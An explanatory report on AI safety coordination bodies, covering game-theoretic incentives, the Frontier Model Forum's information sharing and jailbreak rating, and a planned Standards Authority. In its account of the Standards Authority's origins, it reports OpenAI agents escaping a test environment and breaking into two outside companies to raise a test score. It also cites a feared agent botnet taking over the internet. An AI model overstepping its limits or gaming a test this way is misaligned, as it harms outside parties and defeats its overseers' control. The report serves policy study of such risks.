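# Federations and alliances for coordinating AI safety practice among developers and deployers

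## Federations and alliances: what members give up, and why AI firms might join

Developers, the firms that build artificial intelligence (AI) models or systems, and deployers, the organisations such as hospitals and banks that use AI systems, both work on safety. They test models before release, guard them against theft and misuse, monitor them in use and deal with accidents. Each can do this work alone, but some also do part of it together by sharing findings, agreeing on common methods or binding themselves to common rules. For that they need a coordinating body, which is any organisation, loose or tight, through which firms in one industry coordinate. Nuclear operators, chemical makers, airlines and stockbrokers set up such bodies long before AI firms did. The best-known one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, through which several large developers share safety information about frontier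 models, the most capable models at a given time.

Coordinating bodies differ most in how much power their members hand over. In a federation, members share information or advice but keep every decision, and they face no penalty for ignoring the advice. In an alliance, members accept common rules, compliance checks, and some penalty for breaking the rules. A federation is easy to join but can require little of its members. Firms hesitate to join an alliance because it can require them to make sacrifices.

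That hesitation long predates AI. *Creating Interorganizational Coordination* (Mulford, Klonglan and colleagues, 1975), a guide for American civil-defence coordinators, lists the reasons local organisations gave for not coordinating with others. They feared losing control over decisions and money, worried about who would get the credit, and expected their own members to object. An AI developer can have all of these concerns, and it also has reason to hesitate because the other members are its rivals.

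### Five questions to ask of any body

Five questions are enough to place a body between the two models.

| Question | Federation | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Any firm in the field that shares the purpose | Firms that accept the rules in advance and meet an entry standard |
| Who decides? | Each member, for itself | The body, and its decisions bind members who voted against them |
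| What must members disclose? | Whatever they choose to | Whatever the rules list, including results that embarrass them |
| Who checks? | Nobody, or the member itself | Inspectors from the body, or an auditor outside both the body and the member (third-party certification) |
| What happens to a violator? | Nothing | A sanction, meaning a cost that runs from private pressure to fines and expulsion |

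The question about violators is the most useful one for telling federations from alliances. A rule that members can break without penalty is only advice. But penalties depend on disclosure and checking, because a body can't punish a breach it hasn't detected. A body that can expel members but has no inspectors is therefore much closer to a federation than its charter suggests.

Admission is less straightforward than it looks in the table, because strict and open standards both have drawbacks. A strict standard keeps careless firms from benefiting from the reputation of careful ones, but it also leaves the careless firms outside the federation, where its rules don't apply. If admission is open and checks are weak, the firms with the most to hide may be the most eager to join. Economists call this adverse selection, and the chemical industry is the standard example.

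Real bodies rarely answer all five questions from the same column, so the two models are ends of a scale. A body may select its members carefully but ask little of them afterwards, or it may require extensive disclosure but attach no consequences to what members disclose. Mulford and colleagues described much the same scale for local agencies, with three levels. Under "influence", organisations meet when they need to, write little down and face almost no sanctions, as in an informal committee. Under "negotiation", participants write the expectations together and enforce them informally, as in a coordinating council. Under "authority", a central body writes the rules and can punish members who break them. Mulford and colleagues warned that some organisations will refuse to take part if anyone proposes more than influence. They also noted that a single project may need two or all three of these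 structures. An AI body could likewise combine a loose exchange of threat reports with one binding rule on pre-release tests.

### The same words with other meanings

Readers may well know the words "federation" and "alliance" with the opposite meanings. In political science, a federation binds its members more tightly than an alliance does. The United States and Germany are federations, with a central government whose laws bind the member states, while NATO is an alliance whose members remain sovereign.

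Organisation theory also treats the federation as a fairly tight arrangement. In 1967 Warren published a typology of the settings in which community organisations make joint decisions, based on a preliminary study in three cities. It runs from the unitary organisation, with one chain of command, through the federation and the coalition to "social choice", where each organisation decides for itself. Unlike a coalition, a federation in this sense has a standing structure that makes joint decisions, subject to the members' ratification. In the 1980s Keith Provan studied how much strategic autonomy an organisation loses by joining a federation. In business writing, a "strategic alliance" may be only a few companies developing a product together.

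From here on, "federation" means the loose model and "alliance" means the tight one. A body's powers determine which term applies, regardless of its name.

The organisation theorists Göran Ahrne and Nils Brunsson use "meta-organisation" for an organisation whose members are themselves organisations, which includes both federations and alliances. The concept highlights a weakness they share, which is that they cannot easily replace a member they expel, as a company can replace an employee it dismisses. An industry body that expels one of five leading developers loses a fifth of the industry it hoped to coordinate, and very likely the developer it most wanted to watch. Its members also have their own managements, lawyers and budgets, often larger than the body's, and can operate well without it.

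### Who runs the body

In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis classified networks by who governs them rather than by how much power they have. They studied networks of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal alongside their own, and identified three forms. Under shared governance, the members run the network together on roughly equal terms. Under a lead organisation, one member, usually the biggest or most central, coordinates the rest. The third form is the network administrative organisation, a separate office set up only to run the network. It may be one person or a full staff with a director and a board, and it is often a non-profit even where all the members are commercial firms, as in two networks of wood-processing companies.

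In their account, four conditions determine which form will work: how widely members trust one another, how many members there are, how much they agree on the goal, and how much specialised skill the joint task needs.

| Form | Trust | Members | Agreement on the goal | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Thin, centred on the leader | A moderate number | Moderately low | Moderate |
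| Administrative organisation | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. A handful of frontier developers would be few enough to govern themselves this way, but they fit the other conditions less well. Rivals in a race have little reason for widespread trust, and Provan and Kenis note that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to work together, because competition makes them reluctant to share information. Testing frontier models also takes skills that a committee of company delegates may not have. A lead organisation would solve the skills problem but create a worse one by putting one developer in charge of its competitors. The remaining option is a separate office, which is slower to win its members' loyalty and which they may come to resent as bureaucracy.

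This is informed guesswork more than measurement. The table condenses propositions that the two scholars built from earlier literature and their own observation, and the limit of six to eight comes from research on small groups of people. Their theory fits federations better than alliances because they assume that members of a network follow its rules voluntarily, which is what an alliance sets out to change. Still, the distinction prevents the common error of judging a body's power by its offices and staff. Five chief executives with a signed contract may form a powerful body, even though one with an office, a director and forty staff may have no power over anyone.

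### Why a firm might underspend on safety

AI firms may not need federations or alliances to make their products safe. Unsafe products lose customers, attract lawsuits and invite regulation, and in most industries these pressures do much to keep products safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accepted that AI companies face the same pressures but argued that the pressures on them are weaker.

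Their reasons mostly concern information and who gets hurt. Buyers cannot tell how risky a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Developers also measure the risk poorly, and a regulator who cannot measure it may be too strict or too lenient. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. When a court buys a biased tool for scoring defendants, for example, the defendants suffer for it. A lawsuit cannot take more from a company than it owns, so the company will give too little weight to disasters whose damages would exceed that amount.

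A deployer might also join a coordinating body because buyers have trouble judging models. A hospital, which isn't competing to build a frontier model, wants to know whether the system on offer works. It can learn that from developers who disclose their tests or from other hospitals that report failures.

For developers, competition makes the problem worse. Suppose that the first firm to market earns more than the second, and the second more than the third. Staff and time that go into safety testing can't go into getting to market faster. A firm that cuts testing therefore improves its expected position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut testing too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are riskier. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all the firms would be better off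 if they all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. At the extreme, they write, the race can use up so much value that winning is barely worthwhile.

The argument holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, as the three researchers, then all at OpenAI, acknowledge. They cite work which finds that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and see where the market went. They analyze pessimistic scenarios and make no forecast. They also ask why drug companies, which care a great deal about time to market, have not raced to the bottom on safety. The most plausible answer, they think, is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made safety failures expensive in that industry. If they are right, the case for a strong industry body in AI gets weaker as governments and courts do more.

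Cooperation in this sense covers only safety spending, and firms can keep competing on everything else. This limit matters because the public benefits when some of firms' collective action problems, such as price wars, go unsolved. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to end a price war, and a safety pact between rivals has to comply with that law.

The underlying model is a small game. Two firms each choose to cooperate (develop responsibly) or defect. Write *a* for a firm's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates and the other defects, *c* when it defects and the other cooperates, and *d* when both defect. If the firm thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

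*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Anything that helps cooperation changes one of these five variables. Firms can trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from joint restraint (*a*), lose less when they show restraint and a rival does not (*b*), gain less from cheating a cooperative rival (*c*), or see a general collapse of standards as more harmful (*d*).

Askell and colleagues draw four strategies from this: correct false beliefs about where interests clash, do safety research jointly, open development to more outside scrutiny, and reward or punish conduct. A federation can do most of this by publishing, convening members, pooling research and praising good conduct. It cannot change a member's *c* directly, but it may not need to, depending on the numbers.

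### Five developers and one test

Suppose five developers of equal size can each run a safety test on their own model before release. Each test costs the firm that runs it $3 million and spares each of the five firms an expected loss of $1 million. The other four benefit because an accident at one firm would expose all five to lawsuits, hasty regulation and public distrust.

Each test costs the firm that runs it 3 and is worth 5 to the group, 1 to each of the five firms. All five should therefore test, since each would avoid 5 in losses and come out 2 ahead. But a firm's own test returns only 1 of the 3 it spends, so testing leaves it 2 worse off whatever the others do. It would lose 2 by testing alone, and it would gain 4 by skipping its test while the other four ran theirs. So no firm tests, and the group misses out on a total gain of 10. Benefiting from others' safety spending without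 spending anything oneself is called free riding.

Skipping the test is also the better choice whatever the firm believes about its rivals. If *k* of the others test, the firm gets *k* if it skips its own test and *k* + 1 − 3 if it runs it, which is always 2 less. In the terms of the inequality above, *a* is 2 less than *c* and *b* is 2 less than *d*, so no value of *p* makes testing the better choice. The five chief executives could trust one another completely and still not test, because trust can change a firm's decision only when the firm would cooperate if it were sure the others would.

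Suppose the firms share what they know. One has already built the test software and another has a list of the failures worth looking for, so sharing cuts each firm's cost of testing from 3 to 0.8. The test still spares the firm that runs it a loss of 1, so each firm gains 0.2 by running it even if the others do nothing. All five therefore test, and each ends up 4.2 ahead. A federation is enough in this case because nobody has to monitor or threaten the firms to make them test.

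Suppose instead that the cost stays at 3, perhaps because most of it is product delay that shared software can't shorten. The firm now needs another reason to test, worth more than the 2 it saves by skipping. An expected penalty above 2 is enough, but imposing one requires an alliance. The fine must exceed the net saving divided by the chance of detection. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must be above 4, and if they catch one in ten, it must be above 20. Better inspection and heavier fines are substitutes up to a point, and members will probably find better inspection easier to accept.

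An industry body without legal backing also cannot stop a member from leaving. A firm that leaves while the other four keep testing gets 4. A firm that stays and complies gets 2, plus any other benefits of membership, such as shared threat reports or customers who insist on the badge. It will stay only if those benefits are worth at least 2 to it. If a member can avoid a fine by quitting when it is caught, it will pay a fine of 4 only if it would lose more than 4 by leaving. An alliance's penalties therefore have little effect unless membership brings benefits that firms would hate to lose.

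### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that the expected loss of 1 is known, but nobody has that number for a frontier model. Askell and colleagues thought the ability to measure such harms was extremely limited when they wrote, and firms may sincerely disagree about their size. A developer who believes the test spares each firm only 0.5 will put its value to the group at 2.5, less than it costs, and will vote against requiring it. To outsiders, that developer looks like a free rider. A federation can help here even when it cannot solve the incentive problem, because its members can pool test results, which may settle what a test is worth before anyone argues about making it compulsory.

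The example also makes the five firms too alike. A very large developer might lose 3.5 from the accident that its test prevents, so it would test even without a rule. A small one might save only 0.2 by testing, which leaves it a net cost of 2.8. If a firm that skips the test has a 50% chance of being caught and fined 5, its expected fine is 2.5, which is enough to deter the average firm in the example but not the small one.

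The five developers in the example choose only once, whereas real firms face the same choice with every release. Suppose they agree that if anyone skips a test, all of them will stop testing for good. A firm that skips then collects 4 this year and nothing afterwards, while a firm that complies collects 2 every year. Even without fines, complying is the better choice for a firm that values next year's money at least half as much as this year's. Askell and colleagues argue that one-off games are too pessimistic for this reason, though they add that very rapid progress would make the real contest more like a single round. The threat works only if the other firms can see that a test was skipped, and carrying it out means that four more developers stop testing their models, which would harm the public.

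The three researchers list further simplifications in their model, and the example shares them. In practice, firms can spend a bit more or less on safety rather than simply cooperating or defecting. Some cut safety without noticing. And where an agreement is vague, an honest member and its critics can disagree about whether the member broke it.

The most serious omission is the rival outside the body. A sixth developer might stay out, skip the test and ship earlier. If its head start takes sales worth 1 from each member, the test effectively costs each member 4, the penalty has to exceed 3, and the gain from full compliance drops from 2 to 1. If the head start costs each member more than 2, all five are better off with no agreement. The problem is worst when many outsiders are close behind the members, as may be the case when some of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters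 anyone may download and run.

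## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing information without binding rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 as an industry group to address the risks of the most advanced AI models. According to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023), they pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six firms as members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee.

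The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting the writing of standards, advancing the science of frontier safety, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Much of what worries a hospital or a bank, such as a biased or unreliable system, falls outside that focus. The Forum is a non-profit in the American tax category for trade associations, is funded by members' fees, and has a policy against lobbying.

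### Members, money and output

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. Firms must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They need a safety record, which includes publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, supporting outside research and having a review process that can delay or suspend a release. They must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

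For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer several months behind the leaders can therefore qualify. The safety condition requires only that a firm have a process that could stop a release, even if it has never stopped one. The criteria apply only to entry, and they do not provide for later inspections or specify conduct that would lead to a member's removal.

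Each member has one seat on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, all employees of member firms and four of them in policy or public-affairs posts. Meserole's office does the daily work, which makes the Forum a network administrative organisation in Provan and Kenis's scheme. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when it came to about $500,000 per member. That is enough to convene experts and publish their advice, but it would pay for little inspection of six of the world's largest technology companies.

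More money has gone through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot for outside research that the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum took over managing the fund after its previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with text and images to measure whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Like the shared software in the five-developer example, it saves each developer from having to build its own.

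The Frontier Model Forum mainly produces advice. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects from red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) to outside assessments. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private.

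In November 2026 the Forum added a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes separate scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A common score would let two firms agree on which jailbreak to fix first. Executives at every member except Meta praised the framework in the announcement, but none promised to use it.

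Elon Musk's xAI is the most obvious absence from the Forum. In June 2026, *Adversarial Distillation*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that a forum without a major American developer has gaps in its information and less credibility. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are also outside the Forum, as are hospitals, banks and other deployers. All six members are technology companies that build frontier models or host them for others.

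### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share certain safety information with each other. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year settling the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers, and had also tried out some briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

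The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

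Only members receive the information, and sharing is voluntary. Suppose a tester at one member firm discovers a prompt that makes the firm's model write working attack code, and suspects that it also works on rival models. The jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, so the firm may share it but doesn't have to. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes, all limited to safety and security, and the other firms may use a shared jailbreak only for those. A rival could test its own model with the prompt, train the model to resist it or add it to a monitoring system, but could not use it in an advertisement comparing how easily the models can be broken. The Forum's account of the agreement describes no obligation for the rival to fix the flaw in its own model or to report back.

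These limits on use, together with a confidential channel the Forum built for the purpose, are the main protection for trade secrets. The narrow scope also helps with antitrust law, under which exchanges between competitors about prices or commercial plans are suspect. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and limited. The Forum's three categories follow the same reasoning, but nobody has confirmed that it covers everything in them. Meserole told the subcommittee that firms needed clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law.

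These safeguards are least suited to information about capabilities of concern, because a developer that warns its rivals that its new model can plan a cyberattack also reveals how far its research has progressed. In its descriptions of the agreement, the Forum does not specify whether members share such findings before a release or only afterwards, when the warning is less useful.

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols in the agreement's first year. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms, but gave no example.

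Neither document includes any figures for the exchange, such as how many items members shared, how quickly warnings reached other members or how many flaws anyone fixed as a result. Neither lists which members contributed. Some secrecy is reasonable because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but publishing counts would not. Without them, outsiders can't distinguish a busy exchange from one in which most members wait for others to contribute.

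### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May 2026 issue brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
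|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After the event, within a deadline | As soon as the firm identifies the incident |
| Who takes part | Firms, researchers and governments, in all directions | A firm informs an authority | The affected firm's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| What a coordinating body would need | Members' trust | Power to compel a report | Staff, access and authority in an emergency |

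The last row shows why a federation is best suited to information sharing. A firm that shares a jailbreak loses little and can expect useful warnings in return, so the exchange can rely on trust. A firm has the least reason to volunteer an incident report when the incident is serious and its own fault, so a reporting system usually rests on a legal duty, which the Forum cannot impose. Incident response depends mostly on the affected developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff. The Forum could pass on warnings or put people in touch, but it has no authority to order a member to switch off a model.

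The Frontier Model Forum also argues for keeping voluntary information sharing separate from formal reporting. Many near misses and odd signals are too minor for a formal report but still worth discussing, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels suit them better. If taking part in a sharing group could trigger a legal duty to report, firms would sensibly say less.

The brief recommends defining reportable incidents precisely, with input from the firms that must comply. This advice is sound, and it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports. Precise definitions prevent a flood of trivial reports, but they can also leave out awkward cases, particularly if the firms help to write the definitions.

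### Using the Forum against distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three Forum members had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by competitors who copy their models. The report relied on people familiar with the matter.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another model's answers. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains a second model on the replies, which gives the second model much of the first one's ability at a much lower cost. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from February 2026, uses "adversarial" for distillation by malicious actors who work covertly or indirectly, often in breach of the original developer's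 terms.

Sharing helps because a single firm may see only part of a campaign. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and that one network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A customer who spreads such traffic across several providers may look ordinary to each. If the providers compare network addresses, account details and the timing of requests, they can recognise that seemingly unrelated accounts belong to one campaign. Legal concerns slow this sharing. CNAS points to doubts about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. It proposes that firms exchange hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that they can match suspicious prompts without revealing the text.

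The safety case for this work is that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer may spend months training a model to refuse requests for attack code, but a distilled copy can learn to write the code while learning little of the refusal. Meserole told the subcommittee that a hostile state could use distilled models to speed up its own AI and then attack American targets, and that once somebody releases such a model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without safeguards. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, treats the matter as industrial espionage and welcomes the sharing as a strong first step.

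City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* gives a plainer commercial explanation, presenting the cooperation as a defence of pricing power against cheaper Chinese models. American developers have spent enormous sums expecting customers to pay for access, and distillation lets a competitor offer something similar for less. Buyers have the opposite interest. City AM mentions Pinterest and Airbnb among the companies that have tried Chinese models, partly to save money. The choice of participants also fits a commercial motive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all depend on keeping their own models ahead. The reports do not list Amazon or Microsoft among the firms sharing this information, and both have cloud businesses that sell access to many developers' models, including DeepSeek's.

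Two hypothetical cases help separate safety motives from commercial ones. If a company distils Claude against Anthropic's terms and gives the copy better safeguards than the original, the worry about missing safeguards disappears, but Anthropic still loses sales. If a company distils an open-weight model, as the licence allows, and releases the result without safeguards, the public faces the danger that the Forum warns about, yet the Forum's brief classes this as authorised distillation. The distinction between authorised and adversarial distillation therefore depends on the original developer's permission, which corresponds more closely to its commercial interests than to the danger. In the Forum's defence, a provider can tell whether a customer is breaking its terms, but it can't know what safeguards a stranger will put on a future model.

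The size of the danger is also uncertain. CNAS believes distillation is helping Chinese developers a good deal but concedes that nobody can measure how much. A proper test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

The sharing very probably serves both safety and profit. It needs no enforcement because each of the three firms gains directly from catching people who copy its models, and so would want to take part even if it cared nothing for the public. Rivals can evidently work together through the Forum when they face a common adversary. It is much harder to say whether they would do so when safety reduces their sales, for instance by delaying a launch, and the distillation work provides little evidence about that.

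### The five questions answered

| Question | The Forum's answer | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Firms that can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, can document a safety record and will contribute for three years | Alliance |
| Who decides? | Each member, for its own safety practice | Federation |
| What must members disclose? | Safety guidelines and review processes in order to join; afterwards, whatever they choose | Federation |
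| Who checks? | The Forum looks at evidence on entry, and nobody inspects afterwards | Federation |
| What happens to a violator? | The Forum has published no sanction | Federation |

The Forum is a selective federation. Its entry conditions offer some protection against adverse selection, since a firm with no safety process cannot join just for the reputation that membership brings. The protection weakens over time, because a member could let its safety work decline after admission and still remain a member.

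The sharing agreement gives members early warning of new attacks, a benefit the Forum could one day withhold from a member. But the Forum now plans to extend the sharing to frontier developers that are not members. That would fill some of the gaps left by the absence of xAI and others, though it would also give those firms one less reason to join.

### Can a body that binds nobody be useful?

Critics complained from the start that the Forum could not compel anyone to act. Futurism, a technology news site, called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. The computational linguist Emily Bender, quoted in PhoneArena's *Apple stays still as Google, Microsoft commit to control AI*, saw the Forum as an attempt to avoid regulation and argued that the rules had to come from government.

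The Frontier Model Forum still cannot enforce its members' safety commitments. Every member has published a frontier AI framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the firm will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The Forum has written detailed advice on how to implement these frameworks. But if a member quietly dropped a test it had promised in its framework, the Forum would have no right to find out and no power to penalize the member.

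Bender's charge is harder to settle. The Forum does not lobby, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies. But in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and the Forum runs one of the existing channels. The advice wasn't neutral, though it falls well short of a campaign against regulation.

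The Forum's best reply to its critics is that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. An engineer who finds an embarrassing flaw will be slow to describe it to a body that can fine her employer. Banks and airlines have set up similar exchanges for security and safety data.

This is a good argument for keeping penalties out of the sharing channel, but not for sparing developers penalties altogether. A separate body could check whether firms run the tests they promise, as long as it couldn't see what they tell each other in confidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A rival proposal would turn the Forum itself into a self-regulatory organisation,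 an industry body that enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Members would then be confiding their failures to an organisation that could punish them, so it would need to keep information sharing strictly separate from enforcement.

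## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's six members, want to set up a second body with more control over its members than the Forum has, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 24 September 2026 The Information reported that the three firms hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The plan took shape over one summer, during which the heads of several rival developers came to agree publicly that AI was advancing too fast.

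### From a petition to a plan

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before their release. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street under a federal agency. Members' fees fund FINRA, and Hassabis expected industry to pay for most of the new body too. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the budget would have to be substantial because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The Forum's budget could not pay for either on that scale.

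On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

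A week later, employees of the leading developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them signed it, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They acknowledged that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", the same problem as in the five-developer example.

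On 12 September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he meant that firms should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that training should halt.

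Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A standards body belongs to the second step, where Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. An antitrust suit over an alleged pact to slow AI illustrated the legal difficulty that same month.

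His rivals replied within hours. Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, agreed too (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). A social media post is a weak commitment, and Musk had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him. Altman's promise about evaluators meant more because outsiders could later see whether he had kept it.

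On 13 September The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three firms had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that went back to Hassabis's proposal.

### What the Authority would do

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李 (Li) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest open account of the plan. It summarises The Information's report of 24 September, which relied on people familiar with the matter. The Authority would support third-party testing before models are released. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how they should carry out their existing pledges, and set up a system for accrediting auditors.

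The work on pledges could change the most, although it sounds the least ambitious. The Forum's members each chose their own wording for their safety frameworks. A firm might, for example, pledge to add safeguards before it releases a model that gives "meaningful help" to somebody making a biological weapon. The firm then decides what counts as meaningful, which test measures it and who runs the test. A common standard could name a test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, set the score at which the safeguards become compulsory, and require the result before release. An auditor could then determine whether the firm had kept its pledge, which even an honest firm and its critics could dispute under the original wording.

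Common rules on incidents would address a similar vagueness in how firms report them. Amodei wrote that events similar to the Hugging Face break-in, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Without a shared definition, one firm may report an agent's escape from a test environment while another files the same kind of event as a software bug, which makes the more candid firm look more dangerous. A shared definition and a reporting deadline would make their records comparable. It is still unclear who would receive the reports. If they went only to the Authority, the public would learn of an incident only when the Authority chose to disclose it.

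A developer that hires and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Accreditation would make this harder if the Authority kept a list of qualified auditors and could strike off those who did sloppy work. But the developers will probably fund the Authority, which would give it a similar conflict of interest. If it depends on three large firms for its budget, it may hesitate to strike off an auditor they like and be slow to accredit one they fear.

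### What the planners have left open

The reported functions answer parts of the five questions and leave the hardest parts blank.

| Question | Reported intention | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Firms that develop the most advanced models | Unknown: the membership rules, and where the "frontier" begins |
| Who decides? | The Authority would write common standards | Unknown: who votes on them, and whether they bind a member that voted against |
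| What must members disclose? | Safety and security incidents | Unknown: what counts as an incident, and whether a member could refuse to report one |
| Who checks? | Outside testers, and auditors whom the Authority accredits | Unknown: whether the Authority would also test models itself |
| What happens to a violator? | None reported | Unknown |

The Authority would be an alliance only if it could penalize violations of its standards. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. With standards and accredited auditors but no penalties, it would be a federation with unusually good information. That would still be useful, since customers, insurers and legislators could act on a published audit.

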